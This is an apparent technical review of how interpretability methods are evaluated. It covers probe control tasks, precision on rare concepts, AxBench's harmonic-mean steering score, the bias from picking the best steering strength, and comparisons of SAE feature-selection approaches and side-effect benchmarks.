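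Tracing a probe's score back through the model can expose a cue that the test data don't reveal. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this for a sentiment probe. The most informative feature appears in 87 of 100 cases but is almost equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than its sentiment. A feature that adds the same amount to every score in a dataset doesn't change the AUC on that dataset. In a mixture of reviews and recipes, however, it could raise the scores of all the reviews, including the negative ones.

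Some probes pass a test designed to defeat surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes to predict what kind of capability a query calls for, then tests them on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B reach 79% accuracy, compared with about 62% for methods that see only the text. Those methods include bag of words and a sentence-embedding model, which is a stronger comparison than word counts because it turns a whole sentence into a vector and can recognise a paraphrase. The probes must be using information that these baselines miss, although a better text-only method might narrow the gap.

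### Control tasks

Even on clean data, a probe may learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that probes can perform well by memorising word identities. If "dog" is nearly always a noun, a probe that recognises the word can label it correctly without any information about grammar.

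Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well probes can score by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The activations can't encode these arbitrary tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

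A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Accuracy on the real task doesn't distinguish the two probes, even though the network could have done nearly as well on random tags. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

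Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. A similar difference could affect layer comparisons in concept detection, where vocabulary can account for much of the AUC.

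*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solver is "a pure memorizer". So high selectivity shows that a probe is bad at memorising words, but it doesn't show that the probe reads grammar from the activation.

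A control can instead target the cue that a researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual activations. All 50 probes at the main layers score higher than this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't account for their scores.

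The corresponding control for AxBench would shuffle labels among texts with the same author and genre. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that GPT-4o mini's texts are more often labeled positive. Subtracting its AUC from the real probe's would give a fairer estimate of how well the real probe detects the concept.

### Rare concepts

A method can have a high AUC on meaningful differences and still be of little use when the concept is rare. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 texts and 1% of them, or 100, express the concept. At its cutoff it flags 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, which is consistent with an AUC of 0.9 or more. It then flags 90 positives and 990 negatives, so its precision is 90/1,080, or about 8%. In a balanced test, the same monitor would have a precision of 90%. With prevalence $\pi$, true positive rate $r$ and false positive rate $f$:

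$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

At 1% prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% for half of the flagged texts to be positives. Whether the method reaches that rate depends on its few highest-scoring negatives, which AUC averages with all the others.

In AxBench's test with 3,600 extra negatives per concept, difference-in-means scored an F1 of 0.711 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. If precision and recall were equal, it would have found about 26 of 36 positives and raised about 10 false alarms among some 3,640 negatives, a false positive rate of 0.3%. The SAE feature chosen by label scored 0.281, which on the same assumption means finding about 10 positives and raising about 26 false alarms. That is still far better than flagging every text, which would score only 0.02. Wu and colleagues chose the cutoffs that maximise F1, and a monitor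 in use would need labelled texts from its own setting to do the same.

Labelling errors also distort scores more in a test this large. Gemma's answers serve as random negatives for every concept, even though some of them may express it. One AxBench concept is "statements or phrases involving the act of saying or expressing something", which would be hard to keep out of ordinary prose. If 1% of the 3,600 added negatives really expressed a concept, there would be 36 mislabelled texts, as many as the labelled positives. A perfect detector would flag both groups, so its precision would be 50% and its F1 0.667. Some of the apparent failure on rare concepts may therefore come from incorrect labels.

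### Are the hard negatives themselves sound?

Hard negatives can be mislabelled too, and because there are so few, each error affects the score more. A perfect detector should score a mislabelled negative, which does express the concept, above about half of the positives. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the hard negatives is mislabelled, the best attainable AUC on them is therefore about $1 - \varepsilon/2$, or 0.90 when one in five is mislabelled and 0.75 when half are. HARP's 0.856 could in principle come from a perfect detector if 29% of the hard negatives were mislabelled.

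Labelling errors of this kind can't easily explain HARP's lead over the activation oracle, though. Both methods are tested on the same texts, and a mislabelled text pulls both scores towards 0.5, so it tends to shrink the gap between them. A person could also check the labels by reading all 48 hard negatives in an afternoon, and the full set of 500 concepts at one layer has only about 2,000.

The narrow range of AxBench's hard negatives is harder to fix. Wu and colleagues accept a word's other meaning only if GPT-4o mini judges it "entirely unrelated" to the concept. For the concept "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", a passage about tree roots would pass, but one about exponents would fail because it overlaps with the concept. This filter helps keep the labels correct, but it removes the neighbouring concepts that a method is most likely to confuse with the real one. Balasubramanian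 and Feizi's example of a hard negative for JSON, code that handles data structures but not JSON, doesn't fit this procedure.

A benchmark could include several kinds of hard negative, such as texts that share the concept's words, its topic, or the format and author of the positive examples, and report an AUC for each kind. Wang and colleagues needed separate tests to find that their probes relied on both sentence structure and alarming words, and a single average would not have distinguished the two. People will also disagree more often about the right label for texts closer to the concept, so several people could label each of these texts independently, and the benchmark could leave out those on which they disagree.

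## How is steering success scored?

Steering tests change a model's activations while it writes, then grade the text. The score therefore depends on the size of the change and on how the test converts the text into a number.

### Adding a direction or clamping a feature

AxBench steers by addition. At each token, it adds a multiple of the concept's direction $w$, which has length one, to the activation $h$:

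$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the steering strength times the direction's highest score on any token in the detection texts. For SAE features, they instead use the highest value listed on Neuronpedia. A strength of 1 therefore adds roughly as much of the direction as the clearest example of the concept contains. Without such scaling, the same strength could leave one method's outputs unchanged and ruin another's.

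Clamping, which Anthropic uses in most of its steering work with SAEs, sets a feature to a fixed value instead. Jørgensen and Hansen run the activation $x$ through the SAE and keep the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. They replace the feature's value $z_f$ with a target $\alpha$, decode the edited list of features and add the error back. Everything except the clamped feature cancels, which leaves

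$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,w_f$$

where $w_f$ is the feature's decoder vector. So clamping is also a kind of addition, but the amount varies from token to token. With a target of 100, a token on which the feature is inactive receives 100 times the decoder vector. A token on which the feature already has a value of 30 receives 70 times the vector, and one with a value of 120 loses 20.

In AxBench, SAE features score 0.165 out of 2 with addition but only 0.088 with clamping, although the two operations should give similar results because a feature is inactive on most tokens. Wu and colleagues also noticed that clamping to a very low value had nearly the same effect as clamping to a very high one. The cause may be their formula, where $z_f$ is the product of the activation and the encoder vector before the SAE sets low values to zero. This product can be far below zero on unrelated tokens, so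 even a low target would require a large addition. If their code follows the formula, the 0.088 score is weak evidence about clamping as Jørgensen and Hansen do it.

### Three ratings for each answer

For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw 10 instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of requests for testing chat models. The steered model answers each one at 14 strengths, writing up to 128 tokens each time. They use five of the instructions to pick the strength with the best overall score, and report the result on the other five. Many earlier steering studies penalise the model for repeating tokens, which can hide the damage steering does. AxBench applies no such penalty, on the grounds that ordinary users don't either.

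GPT-4o mini rates every answer three times, using a separate prompt for each rating. It writes a short explanation before giving a 0, 1 or 2.

- **Concept:** 0 means that the concept is absent, 1 that it is "somewhat present but minimally or awkwardly incorporated", and 2 that it fits in naturally. The grader is told to ignore grammar and logic.
- **Instruction:** 0 means that the answer is unrelated to the request, 1 that it is loosely related, and 2 that it is clearly related. Only the topic counts.
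- **Fluency:** 0 means that the text is incomprehensible or repetitive, 1 that it has noticeable errors, and 2 that it is almost perfect.

The instruction rating doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or useful. A fluent explanation of natural selection that gets the biology wrong could still receive full marks, so AxBench would miss a direction that makes the model less accurate but keeps it on topic.

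Wu and colleagues first asked the grader for a single rating, but it usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the request.

In one example, the model has to explain natural selection while being steered towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With the SAE feature at a strength of 4, it writes a report on natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees. This response gets 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. With ReFT-r1 at a strength of 0.2, the model gives a normal explanation that compares evolution to a playground, and this response gets 0 for the concept. At 1.2, the model writes about picnics, music and laughter and never mentions natural selection.

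### The harmonic mean

The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its concept rating $c$, instruction rating $i$ and fluency rating $f$:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. Only five scores are possible:

| Ratings, in any order | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 3 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2 |
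| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Any rating of 0 | 0 |

The SAE's report on natural selection therefore scores 1.2, while the playground explanation scores 0. An ordinary average would give the playground explanation 1 for being on topic and readable, even though the steering failed. A method could then get more than half of the maximum score without changing the model's behavior at all.

The overall score rises very unevenly with the individual ratings. If an answer already has 2 for instruction and fluency, raising its concept rating from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to the overall score, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. The overall score therefore mostly measures how often a method avoids complete failure, and it depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between "absent" and "somewhat present".

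AxBench computes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings before averaging across answers, so two methods with identical average ratings can get different scores. Suppose one method's answers all receive (1, 2, 2) for concept, instruction and fluency, while another's receive (2, 2, 2) half the time and (0, 2, 2) otherwise. Both average (1, 2, 2), but the first method scores 1.5 and the second scores 1.0. A third method whose answers receive (2, 0, 2) half the time and (0, 2, 2) otherwise would average (1, 1, 2) but score zero, because none of its answers both expresses the concept and follows the instruction.

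Any answer that scores above zero scores between 1 and 2, so the share of such answers lies between half the published average and the average itself. For example, an average of 0.165 means that only 8–17% of the answers scored above zero.

### What the methods scored

The table gives each method's average over the four layers, followed by its score at each layer. The maximum is 2.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
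|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature chosen on training data | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
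| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

For prompting, GPT-4o mini writes a detailed instruction to include the concept in every answer, and the benchmark puts this instruction before the user's request. LoRA and LoReFT are finetuning methods that train a small number of added parameters on the positive examples, LoRA to change the model's weights and LoReFT to edit its activations. None of these three methods has a steering strength to tune.

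Prompting works much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while difference-in-means and the SAE features gain little or nothing. This is unsurprising, since developers train chat models to follow instructions but did not train Gemma to respond sensibly to vectors added at layer 20. Prompting is the right comparison for someone who wants to control a model, but it is less relevant to whether a direction has any causal effect on the concept.

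Each average uses five test answers for each of 500 concepts at each layer, so it is fairly precise, but the score for any single concept is rough. Difference-in-means scores 45% higher on average than the SAE feature chosen by label, but it scores higher on only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. Ties at zero are probably common when most answers score zero.

Methods that detect concepts well do not always steer well. The linear probe matched difference-in-means at detection but is the worst steering method in the table. Using training data to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. The direction that best separates two sets of texts may differ from the direction in which activations change when the model expresses the concept. Wu and colleagues also tuned the probe's training settings for detection, which may have lowered its steering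 score.

Difference-in-means can also pick up differences in genre, author and formatting between AxBench's positive and negative texts. These differences can help a detector, but steering adds them to the model's output. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on ten AxBench concepts by drawing about 90% of the training examples from a single cluster of topics. The steering score of a difference-in-means variant, which subtracts the average over many concepts, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic's direction from the steering vector brought the score back up to 0.583. A low steering score can therefore come from a direction that includes unrelated features, even if the model represents the concept along a cleaner one.

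### How much would an unsteered model score?

AxBench's main results don't include the model without steering, so the lowest scores are hard to interpret. Xenos and colleagues report scores between 0.15 and 0.17 for three unsteered models on 50 AxBench concepts, about the same as the SAE features in the table above. An unsteered model can score above zero because some concepts appear in almost any text. For example, one AxBench concept is "statements about the nature and condition of entities", which describes a lot of ordinary writing.

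SAE features may still have an effect. Xenos and colleagues use a different grader, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and allow answers of up to 300 tokens, which leaves more room for a concept to appear by chance. The linear probe's score of 0.098 also suggests that the baseline was lower for Wu and colleagues. If an unsteered model scored 0.16 in their setup, a very weak steering strength would score about the same, and the procedure would usually select it, giving the probe a score near 0.16. This reasoning fails only if even the weakest strength damages the text.

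*From Stories to Features* (2026), which uses the same three ratings, avoids the problem by subtracting the score of an unsteered answer to the same prompt. A difference of zero then means the steered answer scored no better than the unsteered one, whichever grader and concepts the study uses.

### Stronger steering and its cost

Raising the steering strength can improve the concept rating but lowers the instruction rating. Wu and colleagues found that the instruction rating fell steadily for every method. The concept rating rose with strength at the later layers, but at the earlier layers it rose and then fell, presumably because the text became too incoherent to express anything. *From Stories to Features* reports the same trade-off and also found that fluency fell.

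The harmonic mean therefore tends to peak at a moderate steering strength. A weak push might give ratings of (0, 2, 2), a moderate one (1, 2, 2) and a strong one (2, 0, 1), for scores of 0, 1.5 and 0. For some concepts, the model may stop following the request before the push is strong enough for the concept to appear. No strength then works, even though the direction affects the concept.

A single score at one strength doesn't show this pattern. A fuller comparison is to plot the concept rating against the instruction rating as the strength changes, with one curve per method. ReFT-r1 then has the highest concept rating of the steering methods at every instruction rating, so its lead doesn't depend on how the harmonic mean weighs the two. The plot also removes the need to compare strengths between methods, whose strength scales can differ widely.

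Another option is to set a minimum for quality. For personality traits and emotions, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect a method achieves while fluency and relevance to the prompt both stay above 85%. This suits someone who won't trade readable answers for a stronger effect, but the result depends on the cutoff.

AxBench's 128-token limit may also hide damage that builds up slowly. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations on five concepts and measured the share of replies that scored at least 1 on both concept and fluency. With difference-in-means, the share fell from 36% on the first turn to 10% on the last, as the model got stuck repeating itself. With an instruction in the system prompt, it fell from 91% to 71%. They chose the steering strength using the first turn, so a weaker setting might have kept working for longer.

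### HARP's two steering results

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested steering on the same ten concepts they used for detection, at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They compared HARP's directions with the SAE features whose labels define the concepts, tried seven strengths for each, and had GPT-5 mini give the three ratings. The activation oracle has no direction to add, so they left it out.

| Score, out of 2 | HARP | SAE | Ratio |
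|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (harmonic mean) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Concept rating alone | 0.78 | 0.42 | 1.9 |

The tenfold lead in the paper's summary is in the overall score. On the concept rating alone, HARP leads by less than twofold, because the SAE features often bring in the concept, though almost never in an answer that is also readable and on topic. They score above zero overall on only one of the ten concepts, references to JSON. That concept must have scored about 0.2 to produce an average of 0.02, so the tenfold ratio depends on a handful of answers.

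HARP's own overall score is also low, averaging 0.20. By the rule above, this means that 80–90% of its answers got a zero on at least one rating. At a steering strength of 50, the answers mostly stay on topic, with an average instruction rating of 1.84. At strengths of 200 and above, both relevance and fluency fall sharply.

The two rows of the table describe different outputs, because Balasubramanian and Feizi chose the best strength for each concept separately for the overall score and the concept rating. HARP's concept rating of 0.78 may come largely from strengths at which the text becomes incoherent, so a user could not expect to get it together with the overall score of 0.20.

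HARP's direction is a difference-in-means over sentence pairs, so a natural comparison is the ordinary difference-in-means method in AxBench, which scores 0.158 at the same layer, on 500 concepts and with a different grader. HARP's score of 0.20 is not clearly better, especially since its method of choosing the steering strength is more generous.

### Choosing the strength on the answers that count

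Trying several steering strengths and reporting the best result exaggerates how well a method works, because choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality.

Reporting the best of several steering strengths can inflate a score considerably when there are few answers per concept. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of scoring 1.5, whatever the strength, and otherwise scores zero. The method's true score is 0.15. With five answers at each strength, one success gives an average of 0.3 and two give 0.6. If a researcher tries 14 strengths and reports the best average for each concept, the expected score is about 0.54, so a nearly useless method would match ReFT-r1's score in AxBench. This calculation assumes that success at one strength is independent of success at another. The bias is usually smaller because real answers to the same instructions are correlated and many strengths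 have no chance of success.

AxBench avoids this bias by reporting results on the five instructions that weren't used to choose the strength. In the example, the expected score would be the correct 0.15. But choosing a strength based on only five answers can miss the best one, which lowers the score. If one strength succeeds 30% of the time and the others never do, there is about a one-in-six chance that all five of its answers fail ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$), and the choice is then arbitrary. This lowers the expected scores of steering methods but not those of prompting and finetuning, which have no strength to choose.

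Jørgensen and Hansen reduce this error with cross-validation. They generate 20 answers at each strength, choose a strength using 15 of them, and test it on the other five, rotating until every answer has been used for testing. They repeat this ten times with different divisions and average the results. Each choice uses three times as many answers as in AxBench.

Other papers from 2026 report the best value directly. Xenos and colleagues choose the strength with the maximum score. Balasubramanian and Feizi take the highest of seven scores for each concept. Taking the highest score probably favours HARP over the SAE, because a method that scores zero at every strength can't benefit from a score that is high by chance.

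This matters less when more answers go into each average before the researcher picks the largest. In the example above, choosing one strength for 500 answers at once, instead of one for every five, would raise the expected score from 0.15 to only about 0.18. But all concepts would then have to share a strength, and Wu and colleagues note that the best strength varies by concept. Choosing a strength for each concept can improve steering, but measuring the improvement requires new answers that weren't used to choose the strength.

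A researcher can also fix the strength in advance. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) warns that picking the best strength for each concept can hide how sensitive a method is to strength. It tests its own method, which moves activations along a learned path, at a single setting for all concepts. The scores it quotes for older methods come from papers that tuned the strength for each concept, so the comparison disadvantages its own method, unless someone chose that single setting by looking at the test scores.

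*From Stories to Features* reports results for every strength and layer, so readers can see the whole curve. But one of its summaries shows each model's improvement at that model's best layer. Choosing the layer this way creates the same bias as picking the best of several strengths, though averaging over many concepts and prompts should keep the bias small.

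## Why do steering rankings differ between studies?

In AxBench, SAE features scored 0.140 out of 2 for steering at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports up to 0.470 at the same layer. Jørgensen and Hansen bring the steering performance of SAE features close to that of LoRA, the finetuning method that scored about 0.6. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ranks SAE features near the bottom of 23 methods. These results can all be correct because the studies choose features, concepts, layers and steering strengths differently, and count different kinds of damage to the model.

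### Features that respond and features that produce

AxBench steers with the feature whose label names the concept. That label describes only what the feature responds to, and turning the feature up may have a different effect.

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely in the model's reply. Few features are strongly both. One feature at layer 8 is most active on forms of the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength has no visible effect on how the model continues "She saw a", and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a hair feature at layer 22 instead makes the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess.

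To compute a feature's output score, Arad and colleagues first need the words it should promote. They normalise its decoder vector, multiply it by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the top 20 tokens. Next they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest feature value on that prompt. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model ranks highest as its next token. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

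$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The rank factor barely changes the output score, because any token with a noticeable probability ranks near the top of Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The score is therefore roughly the probability that steering gives to one of the feature's own words. It is 0.81 for the hair feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature. The calculation needs no labelled texts and takes about six seconds.

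In samples of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Most features in the layers between scored low on both measures. Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, one of the layers tested in AxBench, is just under halfway through the model's 42 layers.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test and discarded features with low output scores:

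| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, chosen by label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold gain compares the paper's filtered features with the AxBench scores. The strictest filter multiplies the score of the paper's own unfiltered features by 1.9 at layer 20 but by only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement over AxBench was there before any filtering.

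Some of that improvement probably comes from changes to the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades the answers instead of GPT-4o mini, the instructions are different, and the ratings are averaged in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings and then averages over answers, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose all five answers are rated 2 for fluency and 2 for staying on topic, but only one includes the concept, with a rating of 1. In AxBench that answer scores 1.5 and the other four score 0, for an average of 0.3. Averaging first gives a concept rating of 0.2 and an overall score of 3 / (5 + ½ + ½) = 0.5. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's method, which was used for the competing methods because their scores were taken directly from AxBench.

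The filter also changes which concepts are scored, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, and discarding the feature removes its concept from the average. Arad and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 concepts at each layer remain. In their sample from all layers, a cutoff of 0.01 already removed about 60% of the features. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, because they have a clear link to particular words. A fair comparison would rescore LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means on the remaining concepts.

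Arad and colleagues also make one comparison that is too generous to the filtered features. They report that these features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that figure matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at that layer and LoReFT scored 0.777, so the filtered features would reach 87% of ReFT-r1's score or 70% of LoReFT's.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also supports choosing features by their effect on the output. It ranks features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. On three models, features selected this way steered better than unselected features and features chosen by output score. Those chosen by output score reached only 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255.

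### Labels from Stack Exchange users

Jørgensen and Hansen replace the machine-written labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active, and count the feature as predicting the tag if that share exceeds a cutoff. They try cutoffs from 5% to 95% and keep the best one.

To measure how well a feature matches a tag, they use a calibrated F1. Ordinary F1 depends on how common the tag is, so a score for a rare tag isn't comparable with one for a common tag. The calibrated version estimates what the F1 would be if a fixed share $\pi_0$ of posts had the tag. With $TP$ correct flags, $FP$ false alarms, $FN$ misses and an actual share $\pi$:

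$$F1^c = \frac{2TP}{2TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalises false alarms heavily. If 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", $w$ is about 10. A feature that flags 60 of the 100 posts and six others then has an ordinary F1 of 0.72 but a calibrated F1 of 0.54. The penalty favours a high cutoff, so a well-matched feature is usually active through much of a baseball post, not just where someone mentions the sport in passing. This suits the data, because people often leave secondary topics out of their tags.

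One group of researchers drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keeps the 50 best matches. They steer by clamping, try 20 strengths from 100 to 575, and choose a strength for each feature. They count this as an improvement on AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. But Arad and colleagues chose a strength for each concept when they reproduced AxBench, so it is doubtful how much of the gain comes from this change.

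Steered answers can be odd even when they score well. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translates "good evening" into French but adds a warning to drink responsibly. The answer scores 1.5. When asked to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, the model steered with a dinosaur feature suggests names for a "dinosaur-themed" channel. This answer also scores 1.5, because the grader gives it full marks for following the instruction.

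At layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, features matched to Stack Exchange tags from several forums steer about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the tags. LoRA's score comes from the AxBench concepts, which are longer and more awkward than tags such as "baseball". Prompting scores clearly higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia labels, so the tags are easier targets, and LoRA might well score higher on them too.

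Jørgensen and Hansen consider whether the grader simply understands the shorter labels better. They argue against this because, on the concept rating, SAE steering nearly matches prompting with the shorter labels but lags far behind with Neuronpedia labels. An easier label should help both methods, so it can't easily explain why the gap narrows. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the concept rating stops at 2 and a method already close to the maximum has little room to improve.

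Their own check on AxBench is stronger evidence. They steered with 100 random features, using the original Neuronpedia labels, and got scores that largely agreed with the low ones in AxBench. So the higher scores for tagged features probably don't come from a more lenient test. The check also makes it seem more likely that Arad and colleagues' unfiltered score of 0.387 resulted from their grader or their averaging.

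Even so, the pipeline is a narrower test than AxBench. It searches a large dictionary for the features that best match any tag and tests only those, whereas LoRA can be trained on whatever concept a user supplies. The pipeline's scores don't measure steering towards tags outside the top 50.

The settings could also make the result look better than it is. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted them by hand to raise the concept rating at layer 32 on seven forums: academia, biology, history, law, literature, physics and sports. They did not use chemistry, cooking, computer science, politics or any of layer 17 for this tuning. Effects were mostly similar across forums, which is reassuring. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried another model, Llama-3.1-8B, but did not manage to steer it well with SAEs from the Llama Scope collection.

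Their ablations, which remove or change one part of the pipeline at a time, complicate Arad and colleagues' explanation. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference. Even without it, the features chosen by the pipeline steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. So the pipeline finds features that steer better, as well as naming them better, and it can do this using only what the features respond to. Perhaps this is because a feature that stays active through a whole post about baseball tracks the topic, and a model that represents the topic is also about to write more about it. The "primary" feature, which responds to a single word, would not stay active through a whole post. SAEs with fewer active features per token steered no better than denser ones, although *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* had suggested that sparser SAEs would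 do better.

### Counting more of the costs

AxBench measures two kinds of damage, answers that go off topic and answers that read badly. A steered model could keep both ratings high while getting worse at arithmetic or becoming easier to persuade to do something harmful. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope to measure more of these effects. Its 15 metrics are the concept rating, eleven measures of side effects, one measure of whether steering carries over to other languages, and two measures of dependence on training data.

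The side effects include AxBench's instruction and fluency ratings. The other nine scores come from standard tests that the model takes while steering is switched on:

- exam questions (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy mathematics problems (MATH) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval);
- common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and two scores for social bias (BBQ);
- how often the model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones (both from JailbreakBench).

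For each metric, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's result from the unsteered model's, reverse the sign where a lower result is better, and divide by the metric's range. The composite side effect is the average of these eleven numbers. A value of 0.10 means the results got worse by an average of 10% of each metric's range.

Plotting this composite against the concept rating at every strength gives a curve for each adjustable method. On both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, damage generally rises as the concept gets stronger. Methods that need no training, including difference-in-means and SAE features, do more damage for a given gain in concept rating than methods with a trained intervention. A few weak settings improve a test result. On MMLU, reversing the direction removes these improvements, so they seem to depend on the concept rather than on a general benefit of small disturbances.

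The table shows changes relative to unsteered Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, on 50 concepts found in ordinary text. A-PSR trains a direction at every layer, along with a gate that sets the steering strength for each token. S-PSR does the same at one layer. HyperSteer trains a separate network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept. The random control is a difference-in-means direction computed after shuffling the labels of the training texts.

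| Method | Concept gain | Instruction loss | Overall gain, English | Overall gain, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| S-PSR | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
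| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Seven activation methods in the full comparison, including ReFT-r1, beat prompting when the score counts only concept gain. Only A-PSR beats it when the score also includes topic and fluency, and no method does when the score includes all eleven side effects. A-PSR has a stronger concept rating than prompting, but its composite side effect is 0.12. On both models, no activation method both expresses the concept more strongly than prompting and does less damage.

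That conclusion could depend on giving the eleven metrics equal weight, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other setting had both a higher concept rating and a lower composite than prompting. When every set of weights was equally likely, none did in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, those shares fell to 89% and 92%.

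However, A-PSR beats prompting on one of the two axes, so prompting is unbeaten but not necessarily best. Someone who wants the concept in every answer might accept A-PSR's drawbacks. The tests may also favour prompting. Five of the eleven metrics compare the model's probabilities for preset answers such as A, B, C and D. An instruction to mention baseball may barely affect those probabilities, while a vector added at every token still disturbs them.

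SteerScope doesn't settle the dispute over SAEs either, because it doesn't test the selection methods of Arad and colleagues or of Jørgensen and Hansen. It picks features by label or by their AUC on the training texts, as AxBench did. It does show that on Gemma-2-9B, features chosen by label lower the instruction rating by more than they raise the concept rating.

### Other languages and smaller training sets

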